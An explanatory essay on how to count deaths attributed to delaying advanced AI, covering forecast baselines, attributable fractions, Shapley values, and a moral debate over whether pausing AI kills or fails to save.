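Preventable deaths might rise faster or slower than total deaths. If AI leads to separate cures for cancer and heart disease, many of the very old people it saves will soon die of something else. Treatments that act on ageing itself would prevent a larger share of deaths as the population gets older.

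Official forecasts of deaths already include some medical progress. The United Nations expects life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. If someone starts with its forecast of deaths and then subtracts all the lives that ordinary medicine will save during the delay, they count that progress twice.

#### Research loses momentum

Human research might also slow during a delay. Discoveries usually help scientists make more discoveries, and the example in which human research doubles its pace every decade assumes that this continues. If the doubling depended on AI tools improving each year, and a pause stopped that improvement, the pace would stay constant and the pass-through would stay at 0.9 instead of falling to 0.6. If funders lost interest or teams broke up, the pace might fall.

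Suppose the pace of human research halves every ten years. The pass-through rises from 0.92 in year 3 to 0.96 in year 13 and approaches 1. Human researchers would never finish the cure, because their work would add up to only 14.4 years' worth at the initial pace. The total number of deaths from delay would then have no upper limit. The rising cost of new drugs under Eroom's law is a reason to take this case seriously, although research as a whole could still advance if spending grew fast enough.

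### Does medicine ever make up the lost time?

A delay could leave medicine permanently behind schedule, or medicine could eventually catch up. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers the reverse case, a short burst of progress that puts all of civilisation a year ahead, including science, technology, the economy, culture and moral norms. He expects the lead to last after the burst ends, because everything moved forward together. If only some fields had advanced, the others might hold them back, and the lead could shrink.

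A delay in AI directly affects one field while many others keep advancing, so when the AI arrives, it may have more computing power, medical data and hospitals to work with than it would have had without the delay. Medicine can then make up some of the lost time. In the example with steady human research, it makes up half a year of a five-year delay. The other 4.5 years are a lasting delay, because harder cures also arrive 4.5 years late.

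In his longer chapter on humanity's future, Ord includes changes that fade. He multiplies the effect of a change by a number that starts at 1 and gradually falls, either to zero or to a lower level where it stays. In a simpler version, the effect stays at full strength until a certain date and then disappears. The earlier five-year delay with a ten-year rollout caused 150 million deaths, 30 million of them in years 11 to 15. Under the simpler version, if medicine caught up completely at the end of year 10, those 30 million deaths wouldn't occur and the total would be 120 million.

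Ord also warns that many apparently permanent improvements would have come later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so he thinks inventing it sooner would only have moved history forward, without permanently changing its speed. A scientist whose discovery someone else would have made ten years later has improved the world for ten years. For the same reason, the deaths from delaying AI can have a ceiling. If human researchers would find a cure in year 50, the people it saves after that don't count as lives saved by advanced AI.

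Even a lasting shift in dates does not necessarily cause deaths forever. In the running example, it stops causing deaths once the delayed medicine is fully in use. But if medicine kept improving, so that each year had a million fewer deaths than the one before, being five years behind would cause five million extra deaths every year for as long as the improvement lasted.

Ord's main concern in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* is that faster progress might also bring forward the end of humanity. This concern is harder to apply to a count of deaths. Faster progress could have this effect if a technology that people invent ends humanity, but not if an asteroid does. Ord doesn't try to say which is more likely.

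Suppose advanced AI would certainly kill everyone soon after it arrived. Delaying it by a year would give about eight billion people up to a year more of life, but it would also increase the number of deaths, because the roughly 132 million babies born during that year would die too. So a count of deaths is a poor way to judge a delay that might affect whether humanity survives.

### Which curve fits which assumptions?

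The table shows the running example under the different assumptions, with preventable deaths constant at 30 million a year. All figures are in millions of deaths. Except in the rows for slack and for many cures, there is a single cure, and it needs 50 years of work if people can find it at all.

| Assumption | First five years of delay | Next five years | Marginal cost over time | Highest possible total |
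|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advanced AI, nobody makes progress | 150 | 150 | constant | no limit |
| Human research continues at today's pace | 135 | 135 | constant, then zero | 1,270 |
| The same, with many cures of varying difficulty | 120 | 107 | falls steadily to zero | 600 |
| Human research doubles its pace every decade | 128 | 119 | falls slowly, then drops to zero | 418 |
| The same, but AI multiplies the current pace by ten | 112 | 121 | rises, then drops to zero | 457 |
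| Human research halves its pace every decade | 140 | 143 | rises slowly | no limit |
| AI has four years of slack, and nobody makes progress without it | 30 | 150 | zero, then constant | no limit |

Except in the case with slack, the number of deaths from the second five years of delay is within about 11% of the number from the first five. An ageing population would raise the later figure by several percent in most cases. For delays of up to about ten years, assuming that each year adds the same number of deaths is therefore a reasonable approximation once any slack has run out. The differences between years matter much less than how many deaths advanced AI could prevent and how much slack there is.

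The approximation fails for a delay of several decades. The total might stop growing after 20 years, or it might never stop, depending on what human researchers can achieve without advanced AI. Today's trends favour neither extreme. Human researchers are still making medical progress, so a constant 30 million deaths a year is too high an estimate for long delays. But life expectancy in rich countries is rising slowly, which gives little reason to expect the pace of medical progress to double every decade.

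A government that has already paused AI for five years should usually expect the sixth year to cause about as many deaths as the fifth. But if the pause has caused few deaths so far because AI could be delayed for a time without delaying its benefits, the sixth year could cause more deaths than the first five combined.

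## If several things delay a cure, which deaths belong to which?

A rule on AI is only one of the things that can delay a cure. Trials can be slow, research money short, chips scarce, and doctors reluctant to prescribe something new. When two delays hold up the same cure, critics of each may blame it for the same deaths, and adding their figures together would count those deaths twice. Deaths can also go uncounted, because the people responsible for each delay may be able to prove that ending it alone would have saved nobody, even though ending all of the delays would have saved millions.

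### Two delays, arranged three ways

Suppose that in the running example, with 30 million preventable deaths a year, the cure would reach patients at the start of 2035 without any delays, but two steps are each delayed by five years. The number of deaths depends on how the two steps fit together.

Suppose a rule holds back advanced AI by five years, and the drug the AI designs then waits another five years because nobody will pay for a trial. The cure comes in 2045, ten years late, and 300 million people die. Either repealing the rule or paying for the trial on time would bring the cure forward to 2040 and save 150 million of them, so the two counts add up to the full 300 million.

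Now suppose that money is no problem, but hospitals are also five years late in building the wards that the trial needs, during the same five years in which the rule holds back the AI. The trial needs both the drug and the wards, so the cure comes in 2040 and 150 million people die. Ending only one of the delays would save nobody, because either the drug would wait five years for the wards or the wards would stand empty for five years until the drug was ready. Ending both would save all 150 million.

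Finally, suppose either AI or a university team working without advanced AI could have produced the cure in time for 2035. The rule delays the AI by five years and a funding cut delays the team by five years, so again the cure comes in 2040 and 150 million people die. Ending either delay would have saved all of them. An opponent of the rule and an opponent of the funding cut can each correctly attribute 150 million deaths to the policy they oppose, but their figures add up to twice the number of people who died.

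| How the delayed steps fit together | Cure is late by | Deaths from both delays | Saved by ending the AI rule alone | Saved by ending the other delay alone | Sum of the separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 10 years | 300 million | 150 million | 150 million | 300 million |
| Side by side, both necessary | 5 years | 150 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two routes, either enough | 5 years | 150 million | 150 million | 150 million | 300 million |

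If the delays have different lengths, *a* and *b* years, the cure is *a* + *b* years late when one step follows the other. It is late by the longer delay when it needs both steps at once, and by the shorter one when either route is enough.

The death counts for consecutive delays add up, but they don't divide the dead into one group for each delay. Ending either delay alone would bring the cure in 2040, in time for someone who would otherwise die in 2042 but not for someone who would die in 2037. Repealing the rule alone would therefore save the same 150 million people as paying for the trial alone, those who would otherwise die from 2040 to 2044. The 150 million who would die before 2040 would survive only if both happened.

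Separate counts for each cause can add up to the right total even when the causes overlap in every case. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example from epidemiology in which two people are exposed to the same two hazards. One would fall ill from either hazard alone (competitive action), and the other falls ill only from the combination (synergistic action). Removing either hazard alone spares only the second person, and removing both spares both people. The totals are the same as if each hazard had harmed one person on its own.

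### Why shares of a disease can exceed 100%

An attributable fraction is the share of a disease's cases that would not have occurred without some exposure, such as smoking. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses invented rates of head and neck cancer to show why the fractions for different exposures often add up to more than 100%. Each year, the disease affects 1 in 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 in 100,000 who drink but don't smoke, 4 in 100,000 who smoke but don't drink, and 12 in 100,000 who do both.

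If people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, they would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. If they had never drunk, they would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 8, or 67%. The two fractions add up to 142% because 6 of the 12 cases needed both smoking and alcohol, and each fraction includes those 6.

Rothman and Greenland use the point to answer an objection from the 1970s. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. But the same case of cancer can require both asbestos and smoking, so a large share for one doesn't limit the share for the other. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of such shares has no upper limit. For the same reason,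 even if slow trials account for 90% of the deaths from a late cure, AI rules could account for more than 10%.

In real statistics too, the shares of deaths attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. A worldwide study of disease attributed 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to eating too little fruit, 18.6% to excess weight and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, point out that these add up to 115.8% and leave no share for any other cause.

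Percentages can also add up to too much when no case has two causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which one exposure doubles the risk for 20% of people, another triples it for a different 30%, and nobody has both. The usual formula attributes 16.7% of cases to the first exposure and 37.5% to the second, or about 54% together, but the two exposures account for only about 44%. The formula calculates each fraction as if the other exposure caused no disease, which makes the total number of cases too small and the fraction too large. Dividing each exposure's excess cases by the actual total gives 11% and 33%.

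### Sharing out the total

One way to make the shares add up is to remove the causes one at a time. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) describes two measures that Eide and Gefeller introduced in 1995. A sequential attributable fraction is the further fall in disease from removing one cause after certain others have been removed. An average attributable fraction is the mean of a cause's sequential fractions over every possible order of removal.

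Among the smokers who drink, removing smoking first prevents 9 of the 12 cases, and removing alcohol then prevents 2 more. In the opposite order, removing alcohol prevents 8 cases and removing smoking prevents 3. The total is 11 either way, since one case would occur without smoking or alcohol. Averaged over the two orders, smoking accounts for 6 cases and alcohol for 5.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the same calculation in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint venture. Each partner's share, now called the Shapley value, is the amount that partner adds by joining, averaged over all the orders in which the partners could join.

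For the late cure, when the AI and the hospital wards are both late, ending one delay saves nobody, and then ending the other saves 150 million people. Averaged over the two possible orders, each delay gets 75 million deaths. When there are two routes to the cure, ending either delay saves 150 million and then ending the other saves nobody else, so each again gets 75 million. When the delays follow each other, each gets 150 million of the 300 million deaths.

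In the earlier example of the pause and the chip shortage, 60 million deaths were due only to the pause, and either cause was enough for the other 90 million. The Shapley value splits those 90 million equally, giving 105 million deaths to the pause and 45 million to the shortage. The pause's share equals its expected toll when the shortage had a 50% chance of happening, because averaging over both orders gives equal weight to a world with the shortage and one without it.

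The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of causes. Five delays can end in 120 different orders. Ferguson and colleagues study ten risk factors for stroke, which have over 3.6 million orders, and recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000. They also warn that risk factors affect each other. For example, a better diet lowers blood pressure, so removing poor diet leaves fewer strokes for blood pressure treatment to prevent. Delays can also affect each other. Repealing a rule on AI could worsen a chip shortage, because developers would rush to buy chips, or it could persuade hospitals to start building sooner.

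The shares also depend on how someone lists the causes. Suppose the hospitals' problem is listed as two problems, too few wards and too few nurses, each of which would hold up the trial for the full five years. The list now has three delays instead of two, so the AI rule's share falls from 75 million deaths to 50 million, although the actual delays are the same. A lobbyist can therefore shrink one policy's share by listing the other causes in more detail.

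Rothman and Greenland doubt that there is any reasonable way to divide a case between two causes when it needed both. Their example is yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one and call it genetic. A farmer who owns only that strain, and feeds some of the birds white corn, will blame the diet. Similarly, if every country had slow trials but only some restricted AI, a comparison between countries would make the restrictions look like the whole cause.

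#### How much of AI risk comes from competition?

Researchers already run into this problem when they study AI policy. Gan, whose arrival-date formula gave the earlier estimates for a halt, also asks why competing labs develop AI so much faster than they would under a common rule. In the main version of the model, three racing labs have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with about 6% under the common rule. Gan attributes the gap of 69 percentage points partly to competition for a commercial prize that favours early arrival, and partly to each lab taking account of only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

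If the contest for the prize ends first, the risk falls to 12%, so the contest appears to explain 63 points of the 69-point gap, or 91%. If the labs first take full account of the danger, the risk falls to 33%, and ending the contest then removes the last 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

One remedy alone would remove 63 points and the other alone would remove 42. These add up to 105, more than the whole gap of 69. The effects overlap for the same reason that ending either delay was enough when there were two routes to the cure. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to anything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Each cause therefore strengthens the other, and the labs race at full speed only when both are present.

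The result also depends on the assumed level of danger. If racing has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap in one order and 20% in the other. The average is 44%, which makes the contest the smaller cause in this version of the model, although it is the larger cause on average in the other version.

### What a share leaves out

A serious drawback of the Shapley value is that it divides up a total without forecasting what changing one policy would achieve. It assigns 75 million deaths to the AI rule whether repealing the rule would save nobody or 150 million people.

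Lee and Wu's figures for oral cancer among men in Taiwan show how large the error can be. They attribute 19.7% of deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the two in combination and 34.7% to neither. Splitting the combined share equally would attribute about 32% of deaths to betel quid. But ending betel chewing would prevent all the deaths in the combined share as well as those from betel quid alone, or 45.6% of the total.

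The two kinds of figure have different uses. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* notes that researchers sometimes use attributable fractions only to summarize what they know. For example, because the main risk factors for breast cancer account for about 25% of cases, some conclude that 75% of the disease remains unexplained. They aren't proposing to remove the risk factors, whereas a government deciding whether to repeal a rule needs to know what the repeal would change.

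The philosopher Derek Parfit made the same objection to dividing up the credit for good deeds, an approach he called "the share-of-the-total view". To show that it misleads people, he invented two rescue missions, which Philosophy Now retells. In both, a hundred people will die unless rescuers reach them.

In one mission, four other rescuers are already enough to save all hundred people. You could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you join, you save nobody, because the hundred will live without your help, and the ten die. Yet an equal share of the credit for the hundred would be 20 lives, more than the ten you could save alone.

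In the other mission, rescuing a hundred people takes exactly four rescuers, and you are the fourth. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere, which is more than your 25-life share of the joint rescue, but then all hundred would die.

A parliament with time for only one reform could choose the wrong one if it relied on each cause's share of the deaths. Suppose the cure needs both the AI and the hospitals, both are late, and a vaccination programme would save 20 million people. The AI rule's share is 75 million, so repealing it looks better than the programme, but repeal alone would save nobody because the hospitals would still be late. Now suppose either of two routes could deliver the cure, repeal would open one of them, and the programme would save 100 million. The programme looks better if the rule's share is still 75 million, but repeal would save 150 million.

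Parfit's alternative is to ask what difference each choice makes. Each answer can be correct even though the differences often sum to more than the total, so they shouldn't be added together. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate that the writer wins by two judges' votes to one. The writer and the two judges who voted for the writer were each necessary for the win, so each of the three made the whole difference.

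Looking at one choice at a time also has a weakness. When the AI and the wards are both late, the minister for technology can truthfully say that repealing the rule alone would save nobody, and the minister for health can say the same about building wards. If both therefore do nothing, 150 million people die. Parfit thought that people in such situations must also consider what they could achieve together.

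### When either cause would have been enough

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. In the usual example, two people shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so each shooter can say he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody is responsible.

Parfit looks for the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is both shooters, and both acted wrongly. The deaths from the late AI and the late wards are similar, because the two ministers could have prevented them only by both acting differently.

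Parfit added a qualification that matters for anyone who adopts a policy because of what others are doing. Suppose Sam is certain to kill someone within moments, and Jane can save another innocent person only by killing Sam's victim first. Parfit held that only Sam acts wrongly if Jane would never have killed the victim otherwise. The victim would have lived if Sam had not been about to kill them.

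A government might likewise pause AI for five years only because it knows that hospitals can't run the trials before then. If it would have dropped the pause had the hospitals been ready, the late hospitals alone account for the deaths. If it would have paused AI regardless, the pause belongs to the group of causes too. In both cases, the AI and the hospitals are ready on the same dates and the same number of people die. The cases differ only in what the government would have done had the hospitals been ready, which outsiders may find very hard to establish.

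### Does slowing AI kill people or fail to save them?

Counting deaths does not establish who is to blame for them. Andreessen treats the two as the same when he calls deaths from slower AI "a form of murder". Critics responded immediately but did not address this point. In Fortune (2023), a writer asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI might end. A reporter at 404 Media accused him of attacking a straw man. That accusation is harder to defend now, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommends a halt that would include frontier AI for medicine. The question about the lives that AI might end is still very important.

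A more careful version of the dispute took place in 2026, in the discussion of Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence. Barnett argued that if he got cancer and someone stopped others from developing the cure in time, that person would have harmed him, whatever they called it. An opponent answered that people sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure or an agency that refuses a research grant.

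Barnett replied that if someone holds a gun to a surgeon's head and the patient dies, the gunman has harmed the patient. He thinks a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms patients in the same way, and that blocking progress by force deserves a different kind of blame from merely declining to contribute.

The opponent agreed about the gunman but denied that force explains the harm. A surgeon who walks out during an operation also harms the patient, without using force. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but the opponent did not think it harms the people who might have benefited from later discoveries.

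#### Preventing a rescue

Both sides rely on a distinction, accepted by many moral philosophers, between failing to rescue someone and preventing a rescue. Most people judge a man on a pier who doesn't bother to throw a lifebelt to a drowning swimmer less harshly than a man who grabs the arm of someone about to throw one. The swimmer drowns in both cases, but many would say that the second man killed her.

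On this test, Barnett is right that a legal ban on advanced AI is not like a scientist's retirement. The companies want to keep working and patients want what they might produce, but the government stops the companies. The opponent also argued that people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless public money has already paid for it. That is a good answer to a patient who demands that a scientist keep working, but a weak one to a patient who only asks the government not to stop a willing scientist.

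Barnett's comparison covers only some of the proposed delays. When Anthropic postpones its own training run, it holds back its own work, as the retiring scientist does. A government that refuses to pay for a trial also fails to rescue, at least if it never promised the money. A treaty that bans every country from building advanced AI, however, prevents a rescue, if one was coming.

That "if" separates the AI company from the surgeon. The surgeon has a patient on the table, an operation that usually works and a duty to finish it. A company training a new model has no particular patient, and its cure doesn't exist yet. The opponent's retired scientist seems blameless partly because his discovery was so uncertain. If a gang kidnapped the only scientist who knew how to make a proven cure, and thousands of patients died before the police found her, most people would hold the kidnappers responsible,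 although they only forced a scientist to stop working. So the use of force and the profession of the person stopped matter less than how certain and how close the rescue was. A pause that began after AI had designed cures and doctors had tested them would be much more like holding a gun to the surgeon's head than a pause that began today would be.

The rescue may also endanger other people. Suppose the man on the pier stops someone from driving a speedboat through a crowd of swimmers to reach the one who is drowning. He is still preventing a rescue, but whether he does wrong depends on how likely the boat is to hit someone and whether a slower boat could arrive in time. Supporters of a pause see themselves in his position, and they believe that rushing AI endangers everyone, including the patients waiting for a cure. Barnett admitted that his case for speed depends in large part on the risk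 being low. A ban is very hard to defend if he is right about that, but if he is wrong, there is a good reason to prevent the rescue.

"Murder" is the wrong word in either case, because it normally means killing someone on purpose. A legislator who votes for a pause expects some deaths but doesn't intend them. By Andreessen's standard, the officials who took seven months to approve the heart drug timolol would also be murderers. Gieringer linked that delay to at least 4,000 deaths.

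By the end of the exchange, the two disagreed less. The opponent conceded that someone who dies is harmed, and said the question was whether to hold the policymaker or the disease responsible. Saying that a policy "causes grave harm" makes it harder to justify than saying that it fails to prevent harm. The opponent preferred to speak of a cost in human lives, and noted that Bostrom is careful to use the word "cost". The opponent added that even using this word means taking fast development as the normal course of events and measuring everything else against it, so the choice of a baseline comes up again.

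None of this changes the number of deaths. A scientist whose retirement delays a cure by a year may account for a million deaths without deserving blame for any of them. Conversely, if a power failure had already made it impossible for the surgeon to operate when the gunman came in, the gunman would account for no deaths but would still have done something terrible.

### How to avoid counting deaths twice

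A last invented example has four delays. Without them, advanced AI arrives in 2035, hospitals are ready to test its drug that year, and the cure reaches patients in 2038 after a three-year trial. But a rule holds back the AI until 2040. A chip shortage alone would have held it back until 2038, and hospitals are not ready until 2039. The trial therefore runs from 2040 to 2043. Doctors then take two more years to adopt the cure, so it reaches patients in 2045, seven years late, and 210 million people die as a result.

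| Delay | Length | Deaths if it were the only delay | Lives saved by ending it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rule | 5 years | 150 million | 30 million | 75 million |
| Hospitals not ready | 4 years | 120 million | 0 | 45 million |
| Chip shortage | 3 years | 90 million | 0 | 30 million |
| Slow adoption | 2 years | 60 million | 60 million | 60 million |
| Sum | | 420 million | 90 million | 210 million |

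If each group of critics counts deaths as though its own delay were the only one, the four claims add up to twice the number of people who died. More than half of the deaths are left out if each group counts only those that ending its own delay would prevent. A few rules prevent both errors.

1. Work out the joint toll first. Compare the date of the cure with all the delays and with none of them. In this example, claims that add up to more than 210 million must include some people twice.
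2. To judge one policy, change only that policy, and state what happens to the other delays. Repealing the AI rule saves 30 million people if the hospitals stay late. If the hospitals were ready in 2035, it would save 60 million, because the AI would then arrive in 2038, when the chip shortage ends. Someone who gives the hospitals a 50% chance of being ready should expect repeal to save 45 million.
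3. To judge several reforms, calculate their effect together. Repealing the rule saves 30 million and preparing the hospitals saves nobody, but doing both saves 60 million.
4. Don't count one delay at several steps. If the trial starts late only because the drug came late, the late drug and the late trial are the same lost years.
5. When using percentages, divide every figure by the same total.
6. Use Shapley values only to describe how a total arose, and publish the list of causes with them. The AI rule's 75 million is two and a half times what repealing it would save.
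7. Argue about blame separately. Whether the rule was a reasonable precaution or an outrage, repealing it while the other delays remain saves the same 30 million people.
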